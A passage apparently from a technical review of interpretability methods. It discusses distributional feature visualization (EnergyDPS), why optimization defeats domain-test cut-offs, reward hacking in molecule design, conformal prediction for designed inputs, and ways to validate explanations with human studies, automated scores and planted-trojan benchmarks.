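All these tests judge a finished image. Zhou and colleagues instead use the natural distribution to decide which images to show in the first place. They treat the explanation of a unit as a whole distribution of images, q, that should activate the unit strongly while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

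KL(q‖p) = average over q of log( q(x)/p(x) ),

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so it leaves this measure unchanged. The task is to minimize KL(q‖p) while the average activation under q is at least a target m.

The solution has a simple form. For any number β ≥ 0, define

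q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

where a(x) is the unit's activation and Z is the average of exp(βa(x)) over natural images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over any candidate q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average activation under q) − log Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and the average activation must be at least m, so no candidate can have a divergence below βm − log Z. If q_β has an average activation of exactly m, it is the only candidate that reaches this minimum. The average activation rises with β, so a computer can find the right β by trial and error. If natural images already have an average activation of at least m, β is 0 and the answer is p.

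The obvious alternative is a hard cut-off, which keeps natural images above a certain activation and discards the rest. Retrieving the top photographs from a dataset works roughly like this. Suppose six of nine photographs show grass (activation 0), two show tennis courts (activation 1) and one shows a tennis ball (activation 2). Keeping only those with an activation above 0 leaves the two courts and the ball, with an average activation of 4/3. The soft version reaches the same average when exp(β) is 4. It multiplies the weight of each court by 4 and of the ball by 16, so grass has 20% of the probability, courts 27% and the ball 53%. The soft version has a lower KL divergence (0.64, compared with 1.10 for the hard one), but a fifth of the images it produces do not activate the unit at all.

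Zhou and colleagues compared the two on an artificial two-dimensional distribution with four clusters, where the activation ranges from 0 to 8 and averages 4. They matched the average activations and measured *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The table also shows how many of the images above the hard cut-off lie within 0.05 of it, and how much the distribution changes when the target rises by 0.08.

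| Average activation | Constraint | Share just above the cut-off | Total variation from natural data | Change when the target rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hard | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Soft | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Hard | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Soft | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Hard | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Soft | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

The soft version stays closer to the natural data and changes more gradually. The minimization guarantees its lower KL divergence, because the hard version is among the candidates. The total variation figures are more informative because the theory does not guarantee them in general, although they come from a toy problem without images.

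Zhou and colleagues also criticize activation maximization for returning the single highest point of a distribution, which can be as untypical as the origin of a high-dimensional normal distribution. That is true, but an untypical image can still be a good explanation. Suppose natural images follow the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the unit's activation is w·x, where w has length 1. The soft solution is then a normal distribution centred on βw. Its highest point is βw, a clean copy of the pattern that the unit responds to. With β = 10, a typical sample contains the same pattern plus noise more than five times its size, so a viewer would learn far more from the untypical image.

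### Sampling images for DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues developed EnergyDPS to generate images from q_β. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, calculates how to change the current noisy image to raise the unit's activation on that prediction, and makes a small change in that direction. An exact method would need a correction that nobody can calculate in general. EnergyDPS approximates this correction, so the proof that the ideal process samples from q_β does not fully apply to it.

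EnergyDPS was tested on DINOv3, a large vision model, using 100 features learned by a variant of a sparse autoencoder. It was compared with MACO, which optimizes an image directly, and DiffExplainer, which optimizes a text prompt for an image generator. The three methods produced similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. On an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On a second measure, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer were nearly tied.

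Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear that shared feature was from 1 to 4. Averaging the four people's individual scores gives 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The published averages differ slightly but show the same clear lead for EnergyDPS. The ratings varied a lot between raters. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS.

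These results show that people find the images clearer, but not that they understand the unit better. Participants did not have to predict how the features would respond to new photographs, so the study does not establish that the images are concept evidence. Four sharp pictures of dogs would get a high clarity rating even if the feature responded to the dogs' collars. The blinded comparison also left out the top photographs from the dataset, which are the simplest alternative.

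### A price in place of a cut-off

A domain test accepts or rejects an image, whereas the distributional approach finds the smallest KL divergence needed to reach a target average activation m. If this minimum divergence is plotted against m, the slope of the curve at each point is β. In the example with nine photographs, β is about 1.39, so raising the average activation from 1.33 to 1.34 would increase the minimum KL divergence by about 0.014. The researcher can choose how much unnaturalness to accept, or show images from several points on the curve.

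Zhou and colleagues measured a related trade-off for one DINOv3 feature, using kernel inception distance, a score for how much two sets of images differ. Two sets generated without guidance differed by 0.32. Guided images differed from unguided ones by 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2, by 49.5 at 10.3 and by 64.7 at 16.2. No point on this scale is an obvious cut-off.

Images at lower activation levels can also show what an extreme image leaves out. For another feature, low-activation images showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and high-activation images showed a tennis ball. A viewer who saw only the extreme images would have concluded that the feature responds to balls. The researchers selected this single example, but images at several activation levels could help more generally. In the earlier example of two units that both respond fully to strong stripes, an image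 of moderate stripes labelled with its activation would distinguish them.

However, the penalty is only as good as the model of natural images. The method uses a diffusion model in place of the true p, and the weak results for diffusion likelihoods show that such a model can rank unfamiliar images poorly. Sampling avoids part of this problem because an unguided diffusion model produces typical images rather than the single most likely one, but guidance still pushes samples away from the images the model learned to produce.

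### Content that comes from the prior

The main objection is that a model of natural images can add realistic content unrelated to the unit, such as the bird that an image generator built around a curved edge in the experiment on macaques. In the formula for q_β, two images with the same activation get the same multiplier, exp(βa(x)), so their relative frequencies stay the same as in the natural distribution. If a unit responds only to dimples, and 90% of natural images with a certain activation show a golf ball on grass, then 90% of the generated images with that activation will also show grass. The method therefore restores the misleading correlations that optimization was supposed to remove.

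Showing several images helps when the content added by the prior varies. If one image has a bird and the next a teapot, a viewer can look for what they share, but this does not help when the prior nearly always supplies the same background.

Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of the prior by replacing their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The first quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the second barely changed (from 6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations. But quality scores are a poor way to detect the distortion, because a high-quality image of a face can still be a misleading explanation of a feature that responds to mesh. Even the faces-only version scored higher than MACO on both measures.

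In a more revealing experiment, meant to criticize methods that rely on text prompts, they generated images for one feature while steering them towards a description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images' content changed drastically as the steering became stronger. Matching the activation therefore leaves much of an image's content to be determined by something else, which was the text prompt in this experiment and is the prior in ordinary use.

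Zhou and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that explanations should be understood relative to the chosen prior, and that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. They defend natural images as a reference because people can interpret them and the network was trained on them. These are good reasons to use such a prior for communicating with people, but they do not show which parts of an image the unit needs. Comparing images from two very different priors would give some indication, as it did for the macaque neurons. If a prior trained on faces and one trained on landscapes both produced a mesh pattern for the same feature, the mesh would more likely come from the feature than from either prior.

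## Why optimization undermines cut-offs set on ordinary data

A researcher who sets a domain test's cut-off to accept 95% of new photographs knows how often the test will wrongly reject an ordinary photograph, but not how often it will accept an artifact. The 95% figure does not apply to an image that a search algorithm chose.

The figure depends on *exchangeability*. Items are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, as with photographs drawn at random from one collection. Suppose the researcher scores 99 photographs and then draws one more. The new photograph's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. Conformal prediction's guarantees rest on this reasoning, which holds whatever the data look like and however crude the score is.

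An optimized image is not exchangeable with photographs, because the search selected it for its effect on the unit. Its score could always rank above the photographs' scores, or always below them. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in protein engineering. A laboratory trains a model on measured proteins, then searches for a sequence that the model rates above all of them. The new sequence depends on the training data through the model, so the model's errors on the training data are a poor guide to its error on the new sequence.

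### How a search finds rare failures

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 candidate images is an artifact that passes the domain test. A researcher who draws one candidate at random will almost never meet such an artifact. But a search over 100,000 independent candidates will meet ten on average, and the chance that it meets none is

(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

The search returns only the candidate with the highest activation, so it can encounter an artifact without returning it. If artifacts, which make up 0.01% of the candidates, activated the unit no more than other candidates do, only one search in 10,000 would return one. But artifacts, by definition, affect the unit strongly. Suppose activation averages 6 for artifacts and 0 for other candidates, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The highest activation among 100,000 ordinary candidates is then about 4.4, so the search almost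 always returns an artifact.

The number of steps in a gradient ascent run is a poor measure of the risk. A run of 2,000 steps produces slightly different versions of one image, so it counts as far fewer than 2,000 independent attempts. But each step moves towards higher activation, so the run can reach images that random sampling would never produce.

### Optima at the edge of the accepted region

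A natural response is to make the domain test part of the search, which then has to

maximize a(x) subject to T(x) ≤ t,

where T is the domain score (higher means more unusual) and t is the cut-off. A smooth function can have a maximum strictly inside the accepted region only where its gradient is zero. If the activation keeps rising towards the edge, the search continues until the constraint stops it, and the result has T(x*) = t.

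For example, in the earlier layer with 2,048 activations, the usual leverage cut-off limits a linear readout unit to about 78 times its root mean square activation, and only a pattern exactly at the cut-off reaches that maximum. A search that could choose any activations within the cut-off would return this pattern, which only just passes the test. Real images cannot produce every pattern, so the maximum they can reach would be lower.

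If the cut-off accepts 95% of photographs, an optimum at the cut-off is more unusual than 95% of them by the test's own measure. The search can end short of the cut-off if the unit's activation peaks inside the accepted region, or if the search gets stuck at a local peak or runs out of steps.

Errors in the domain score make the problem worse. Where the score underestimates how unusual images are, the constraint is loosest and the search has the most freedom to raise the activation. A search can produce inputs that pass its built-in detectors but are still unnatural.

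### The dispute over optimized molecules

Chemists have argued about how far optimized molecules exploit the model that scores them. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested this with control models in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated the experiment and challenged its interpretation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022).

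The experiment used three public datasets of molecules tested against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. Renz and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into halves with the same share of active molecules. They used one half to train the target model, whose score the search would maximize, and a control model that differed only in its random seed. They used the other half to train a second control model. All three models were random forests, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted it to be active.

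They then ran three search algorithms. One mutated and recombined the molecules' structures, another was a language model that wrote molecules as text and learned from its own best results, and the third moved a swarm of points through a neural network's compressed description of molecules. The target score rose during the searches, but the control scores ended lower on average and sometimes fell. The generated molecules also resembled the target model's training half more than the other half. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of the target model and its data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that this requires withholding data that could have improved the target model.

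The conclusion assumes that the three models agreed about ordinary molecules. To check this, Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training and enlarged this sample tenfold by varying the chemical groups attached to the molecules' benzene rings. On these molecules, which no search had produced, the target model and the control trained on the other half disagreed more as the target score rose, with a mean difference of about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, even the molecules with the highest target scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had control scores below 0.2.

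Regression to the mean can explain a gap of this size. Suppose both models' scores average 0.1 and have the same spread, with a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.25. A molecule with a target score of 0.6 is 0.5 above average, so its expected control score is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.23. Choosing the top molecules from a list is already a small search, and part of their high scores comes from errors specific to the model that ranked them. The dispute is therefore about whether generated molecules do worse on the control models than ordinary molecules with the same target score.

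Langevin and colleagues used the held-out molecules to estimate which control scores to expect at each target score. During the searches, the average control scores did not fall below the expected 95% range. This test is lenient because averages vary less than the scores of individual molecules, which the range describes. For EGFR, they also had no held-out molecules with target scores above 0.6 for comparison.

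They then ran the searches on two tasks where the models agreed beforehand. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they used forests of 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules in each final branch instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorize single molecules. The gap between target and control scores largely disappeared.

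This is good evidence that disagreement between the models caused much of the original gap, but it does not isolate that cause, because Langevin and colleagues also changed where the searches started, from a random selection in a large public database to the held-out molecules. Pairing similar molecules also made the ALDH1 control less independent, since models trained on near-twins may share mistakes. Langevin and colleagues accept that the original searches may still have exploited quirks. The original datasets were also very small. EGFR had only 40 active molecules, so each half contained about 18 after the 10% was set aside.

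Even where the control scores agreed with the target score, many of the molecules were chemically poor. For both tasks, the language model produced molecules that no medicinal chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The target and control models used the same kind of fingerprint and were trained on similar molecules, so their scores could agree even on a structure for which neither model was reliable.

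Agreement between models also doesn't show that a molecule works. *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) describes proposed molecules that are often inactive when chemists make and test them. It attributes this mostly to over-optimizing predicted scores while the real scores stagnate or fall.

For optimized images, the dispute suggests measuring an excess gap:

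excess gap = (average gap for optimized inputs) − (average gap for natural inputs with the same target score),

where the gap is the target score minus the control score. If the gap is 0.4 for optimized images and 0.3 for photographs that score equally high on the target, only 0.1 counts against the search. The two AlexNets in the study by Nguyen and colleagues agreed only in part about the evolved images. The right comparison is with their agreement about real photographs that gave the first network equal confidence.

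Hidden units need an extra step because no neuron in a control network automatically corresponds to the one under study. A researcher could choose the neuron whose activations on photographs correlate best with the original's. The match will be imperfect, so the two neurons will differ on photographs too. Without the comparison at matched scores, she would wrongly attribute the whole gap on optimized inputs to the search.

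### Searches that include the domain

Some chemists now enforce the applicability domain during the search. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for molecules that inhibit EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate model predicted each property. A molecule received a reward only if its highest Tanimoto similarity to each model's training data reached that model's cut-off. The cut-offs were 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability.

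Without these cut-offs, the search found molecules that had good predicted properties but were very different from the training data and from known EGFR inhibitors. With them, the results contained a ring structure typical of such inhibitors. This is only weak evidence that the cut-offs work, because they had already required the molecules to resemble the training data.

A better check was to remove approved EGFR drugs from the prediction models' training data and run the search again. The new search produced gefitinib, an approved cancer drug, among other molecules. In another test, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed 777 molecules that closely resembled molecules in the other datasets, and the search recovered some known inhibitors with high measured activity. A constrained search can therefore still reach effective molecules, but these tests did not measure what share of its proposals would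 work. The molecule-generating program had also learned from 224,153 molecules in a public database, which may have included the withheld drugs.

An optimization program chose the cut-offs by running the design process repeatedly and looking for the combination that best balanced strictness against good predicted properties. Cut-offs chosen this way have no fixed acceptance rate on ordinary molecules. Yoshizawa and colleagues also warn about *activity cliffs*, where very similar molecules have very different effects. Because of these cliffs, a prediction can be badly wrong even for a molecule close to the training data.

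Counterfactual explanation methods can include the domain as a penalty instead of a cut-off. *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach because existing methods often suggest changes that are unrealistic for the people who receive them. It measures the size of a change by Mahalanobis distance, so a change that goes against the correlations in the data counts as larger. It also adds a penalty based on the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. For the 22-year-old loan applicant, ten more years in the job without ten more years of age would be penalized heavily. With a penalty, the result need not lie at a cut-off, but the search can still accept a more unusual case if that makes the change smaller.

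### Why a measure used in the search cannot check the result

Suppose a domain test accepts 95% of informative visualizations and 10% of artifacts, and half of a researcher's images are artifacts. The probability that an image that passes is informative is then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If she builds the test into the search, every result passes, whether or not it is an artifact, so a pass gives her no information. The constraint may have led the search to produce fewer artifacts, but she needs a different measurement to find out.

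Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, warn that relying on a high predicted score is riskier when the same model supplied the reward for the search. They also discuss docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. These scores tend to be better for larger molecules, so a search can improve them by adding atoms.

One solution is to keep some detectors out of the search. Ali (2026) did this in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* for counterfactual explanations of two tree-based models, one trained on census income data and one on credit data. The search had to satisfy three detectors, each with a cut-off meant to accept 95% of real cases: the local outlier factor, a nearest-neighbour score and an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate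 a case from the rest. To avoid what Ali calls "teaching to the gate", Ali tested the results with two other detectors. One was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and the other was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the data.

| Data | Detectors in the search | Cases solved | Flagged by Gaussian mixture | Flagged by one-class SVM | Average cost of the change |
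|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 59.7% | 6.7% | 16.3% | 2.86 |
| Income | All three | 54.2% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 2.72 |
| Credit | None | 92.4% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 0.44 |
| Credit | All three | 31.8% | 12.7% | 0.8% | 0.75 |

The held-out detectors also flagged fewer results when the search had to satisfy the other three. But the table overstates the benefit of constraining the search, because the constrained search failed on many cases and the averages cover only its successes. Ali therefore compared the two searches on the income cases that both solved. On those cases, the share flagged by the one-class SVM fell by 3.0 percentage points, less than a third of the drop in the table, and the average cost rose slightly, by 0.05, whereas in the table it falls.

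On the credit data, the published drops on matched cases are 16.6 percentage points for the Gaussian mixture and 3.5 for the SVM. These figures are doubtful because they supposedly come from 540 matched cases, but the published success rates imply that the constrained search solved only about 490. The isolation forest also flagged 30% of the constrained credit results, even though the search had to satisfy it. Ali attributes this to a later evaluation against a reference cut-off.

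Results may not resemble real people even if few of them are flagged. The Gaussian mixture flagged 7.9% of real people with a favourable income prediction or outcome in the test data, but only 2.0% of the constrained results. The search may have produced cases that are more typical than real ones, just as the mean of a high-dimensional dataset can be closer to the data than any real example is.

The same problem affects feature visualizations. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, makes a generated image's activations resemble those of reference images instead of maximizing a unit's activation. The reference images are random images of the class for a class output, or the image patches that most activate a hidden neuron. In several layers, VITAL sorts each channel's activations for the generated image and for the reference images, pairs them by rank, and adjusts the generated image to reduce the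 squared differences. For hidden neurons, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron, so that grass in the background of bird photographs has less influence on the visualization of a beak. EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model to keep its images natural.

One measure Görgün and colleagues use, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the activations that generated and real images produce in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. For visualizations of ResNet-50, VITAL scored 59 and MACO 361 (lower is better). They acknowledge that the measure is aligned with what VITAL optimizes, so VITAL's low score is weak evidence that its images are natural in other respects.

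CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, provided a more independent test because it played no part in the search. It identified the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP identified the class more often in VITAL's images (68.2%) than in real photographs (64.8%), perhaps because VITAL's images exaggerate the features that members of a class share.

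But a recognizable image can still be misleading, as with the unit described earlier that responds only to the grass around cows. An image optimized to match the activations of reference photographs will tend to show both the cow and the grass. The relevance weighting could reduce this problem if the relevance scores are accurate.

Görgün and colleagues also tested VITAL with 58 people. Participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for hidden neurons matched photographs that strongly activate those neurons, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task is not fully independent of the search, because VITAL had optimized its images to match activations from that kind of photograph. The free descriptions are better evidence that people can recognize the class. Participants were not asked to predict how strongly a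 new photograph would activate a unit.

The reference images should protect VITAL against the altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues, though this is untested. If a unit responds to feathers in photographs, its reference patches will show feathers, and VITAL should produce feathers instead of a donut. The correct answer would then come from the photographs, so a fair test of VITAL would check whether viewers learn anything from its image that they could not learn from the photographs.

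Even a held-out check can become part of the search if researchers use it repeatedly. Suppose an artifact has a 10% chance of passing the check, and a researcher tries 20 independent settings, planning to publish a visualization that passes. If all 20 visualizations are artifacts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To avoid this, she needs to choose the settings before using the check or keep a separate check for the final result.

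### Conformal prediction for designed inputs

Fannjiang and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to inputs that a model helped to choose. They assume that the search changes which inputs appear but not the relationship between an input and its true value. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the n measured examples and the new input equal weights of 1/(n + 1). Fannjiang and colleagues make the weights proportional to

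v(x) = p_design(x) / p_train(x),

which is how much more probable x is under the search than under the process that supplied the training data. To decide whether a possible value belongs in the interval for the new input, the method checks whether the resulting error would be unusually large among the weighted errors.

In the full method, p_design also changes from example to example, because the method replaces each training example in turn with the new input and its possible value, then works out what the search would have produced. With enough data, a researcher can avoid these repeated calculations by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating the intervals on another.

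Suppose 99 calibration examples each have v = 1 and the researcher wants intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. If the designed input has v = 11, its share of the total weight is 11/110, or 10%. If v is any larger, the calibration examples hold less than 90% of the weight and cannot set an upper limit on the error. The interval then becomes infinite, which is correct because the data contain too little information about this input.

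Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins for which other researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations at 13 positions. They trained models on 96 to 384 of these, then sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), where a larger λ means stronger optimization. The intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended, and never more than 92.4%. But with strong optimization and little training data, many intervals covered the entire range of possible values.

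The intervals also showed when further optimization was unhelpful, which the predictions alone would not have shown. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of a natural protein used for comparison.

A larger test used a neural network and more than 8.5 million sequences to design the shell of a gene-therapy virus. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no designs had infinite intervals up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did at λ = 7.

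No one seems to have applied the method to feature visualizations. Doing so would require several things that researchers do not usually have, the first being a measured outcome, in this case viewer error from experiments with people.

The method also needs the probability densities of both the designed inputs and the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues knew how their designs and training sequences arose. For procedures that change an input step by step, they suggest running the procedure many times to estimate its distribution. For an image of 150,528 values, no realistic number of runs would be enough to estimate that distribution without a much simpler description of the image.

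The two distributions must also overlap. If the calibration images are photographs and the optimized images look nothing like them, v is enormous and almost every interval will be infinite. Visualizations of other units would be better calibration images.

Finally, the relationship between input and outcome must stay fixed. An image alone does not determine the viewer error, because a picture of a donut is a good explanation of a unit that responds to donuts but a bad one of a unit that responds to feathers. The input would therefore have to describe the unit as well as the image.

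A researcher could avoid estimating densities by restoring exchangeability among units. She could choose units at random, run an identical search for each, and measure the viewer error for most of them. The visualization of any remaining unit would then be exchangeable with the measured ones, and ordinary conformal prediction would give a valid range for its viewer error. The guarantee would fail if she picked that unit because its visualization looked convincing. It would also hold only on average across units, so a network could still contain a few units whose visualizations mislead every viewer.

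## How to check that a domain test separates evidence from artifacts

To find out whether a domain test works on explanations, a researcher needs optimized inputs that she has already labelled as evidence or artifacts by some other method. If the labels depended on how natural the images look, or on how close they lie to photographs, the comparison would be circular. A better label is the improvement in prediction that defines concept evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this explanation utility:

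utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

### Predictions by people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a given channel of Inception-V1. As a guide, participants usually saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These guide images were either photographs or feature visualizations made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

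In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the same group, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, then tested the claim that visualizations isolate the causes of a response. They covered part of a strongly activating photograph with a plain square, placing it where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in another. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

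| Task | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs | Correct with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 participants | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | close to 50% |
| Two photographs, 23 other participants | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | – |
| Two photographs, only one guide image | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | – |
| Two positions of the square, 50 crowdworkers per condition | 67 ± 4% | 67 ± 3% | 60 ± 3% |

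The visualizations were therefore evidence on average, but photographs were better evidence in the task with two photographs. The comparison gave photographs an advantage because the guide and test photographs both came from the extremes of the same collection. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover natural inputs, which is a good reason to prefer photographs in practice. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others, and units the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

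The task with the square shows why a label needs a baseline. People who had seen no guide images were right 60% of the time, so an accuracy of 67% meant a utility of 7 percentage points, even though it was 17 points above guessing. The simple rule of choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch was right 63% of the time. Showing visualizations and photographs together also gave 67%, so the visualizations added nothing measurable for viewers who had the photographs.

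Utility also depends on how hard the predictions are. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs were again more helpful than visualizations in every network where they tested both. For two networks, they also replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do, but accuracy with visualizations fell close to chance. A validation study that used only pairs like these would label almost every visualization useless, so it could not show whether a domain test separates useful visualizations from useless ones.

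Their published data include the visualizations and the human answers, so a researcher could calculate domain scores for these images without recruiting anyone, though no one seems to have tried. The data suit this purpose because the search stopped at a comparable relative activation for every unit. The main limitation is that about 30 people judged each unit, so a unit's accuracy has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and many individual labels would be wrong.

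### Automated predictions

Human answers are expensive. By the same group's estimate, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participant with DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph q, a program calculates

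D(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating guide images) − (average similarity to the weakly activating ones).

If q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the predicted probability of a correct answer rises with D(q⁺) − D(q⁻) and is 0.5 when the difference is zero. With photographs as guide images, the average of these probabilities correlated with human accuracy across units at 0.80. Because the human answers were noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. The average also correctly predicted which untested units 236 new participants would find easy or hard. For feature visualizations, the published check compares whole networks, so it gives weaker support for labelling single images.

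Using this score to validate a domain test creates another problem. If a visualization is unlike any photograph by DreamSim's measure, its similarities to both test photographs will tend to be low and nearly equal, so the score will be close to 0.5 even if a person could learn something from the image. Distance in DreamSim's representation would then predict the label partly because both are computed with DreamSim. Researchers who use automated labels should measure distance with an unrelated encoder and have people check a sample of the labels.

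Other automated measures assess different properties. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and compares the scores with human judgements. A clear theme can still be wrong, as with the donut that Geirhos and colleagues gave a feather unit. For language models, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a common procedure in which a model describes a feature and a separate step scores the description by the predictions it supports. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that structural shortcuts in the public evaluation data can inflate these scores. Swapping the explanations between units can reveal such a shortcut. If the scores hardly fall, they do not depend on the content of the explanations.

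### Planted features

Another way to get labels is to build a feature into a network and see whether an explanation reveals it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* with 12 *trojans*, trigger features that make a network give a particular wrong answer. They retrained a ResNet-50 on slightly altered data. For example, they relabelled some photographs containing forks as cicadas, and the retrained network then classified 30.8% of new photographs containing forks as cicadas. Four triggers were everyday objects like the fork, four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans.

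They tested nine methods that synthesize images or search for revealing combinations of image parts. For each method, 100 people saw ten results per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method reached 50% accuracy on average. Feature visualization was among the worst methods when it represented the image as a sum of waves, and among the best when it drew the image with a small pattern-generating network. No method worked on the style triggers. Visualizing hidden neurons linked to the target class worked worse than visualizing the class output. CLIP did worse than people at identifying the triggers, so it could not replace them as a judge.

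*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that later methods set a new record on the 12 trojans. It also gives results for four more trojans whose triggers the entrants did not know: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries identified all four. One trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer, and the other ranked words by how sensitive the network was to the corresponding concepts, without optimizing any images. Both used an unaltered network as a control. The entry closest to ordinary feature visualization identified three of the four. Style trojans remained unsolved.

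These benchmarks supply a known cause, but an image that misses the trigger is not necessarily an artifact. The cicada output still responds to cicadas, so a visualization of a cicada's wings may help people predict the output on most photographs even though it fails the benchmark. The entrants Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class score tended to hide planted features behind stronger natural ones. The benchmark therefore measures whether an explanation reveals one particular cause. Casper and colleagues note that it may also be too easy, because networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly.

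In a domain test, planted features are most useful for checking the labelling method. An image for the cicada output that clearly shows a fork should help people predict which photographs with forks activate it. The donut images from the altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues should have no utility for the units they are meant to explain. If the labelling method gets such cases wrong, its other labels are doubtful too. The approach also extends beyond images. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast time series.

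### Concepts and the things that accompany them

An explanation can predict well on ordinary photographs and still identify the wrong concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) demonstrated a version of this with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network layer's activations to detect a concept such as "horse". A probe yields a direction in those activations, and researchers often take its accuracy as proof that the direction represents the concept.

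To test this, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They then collected photographs that the probe wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other photographs without horses. The second probe's training data therefore contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained on false positives in this way identified the real concept correctly 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

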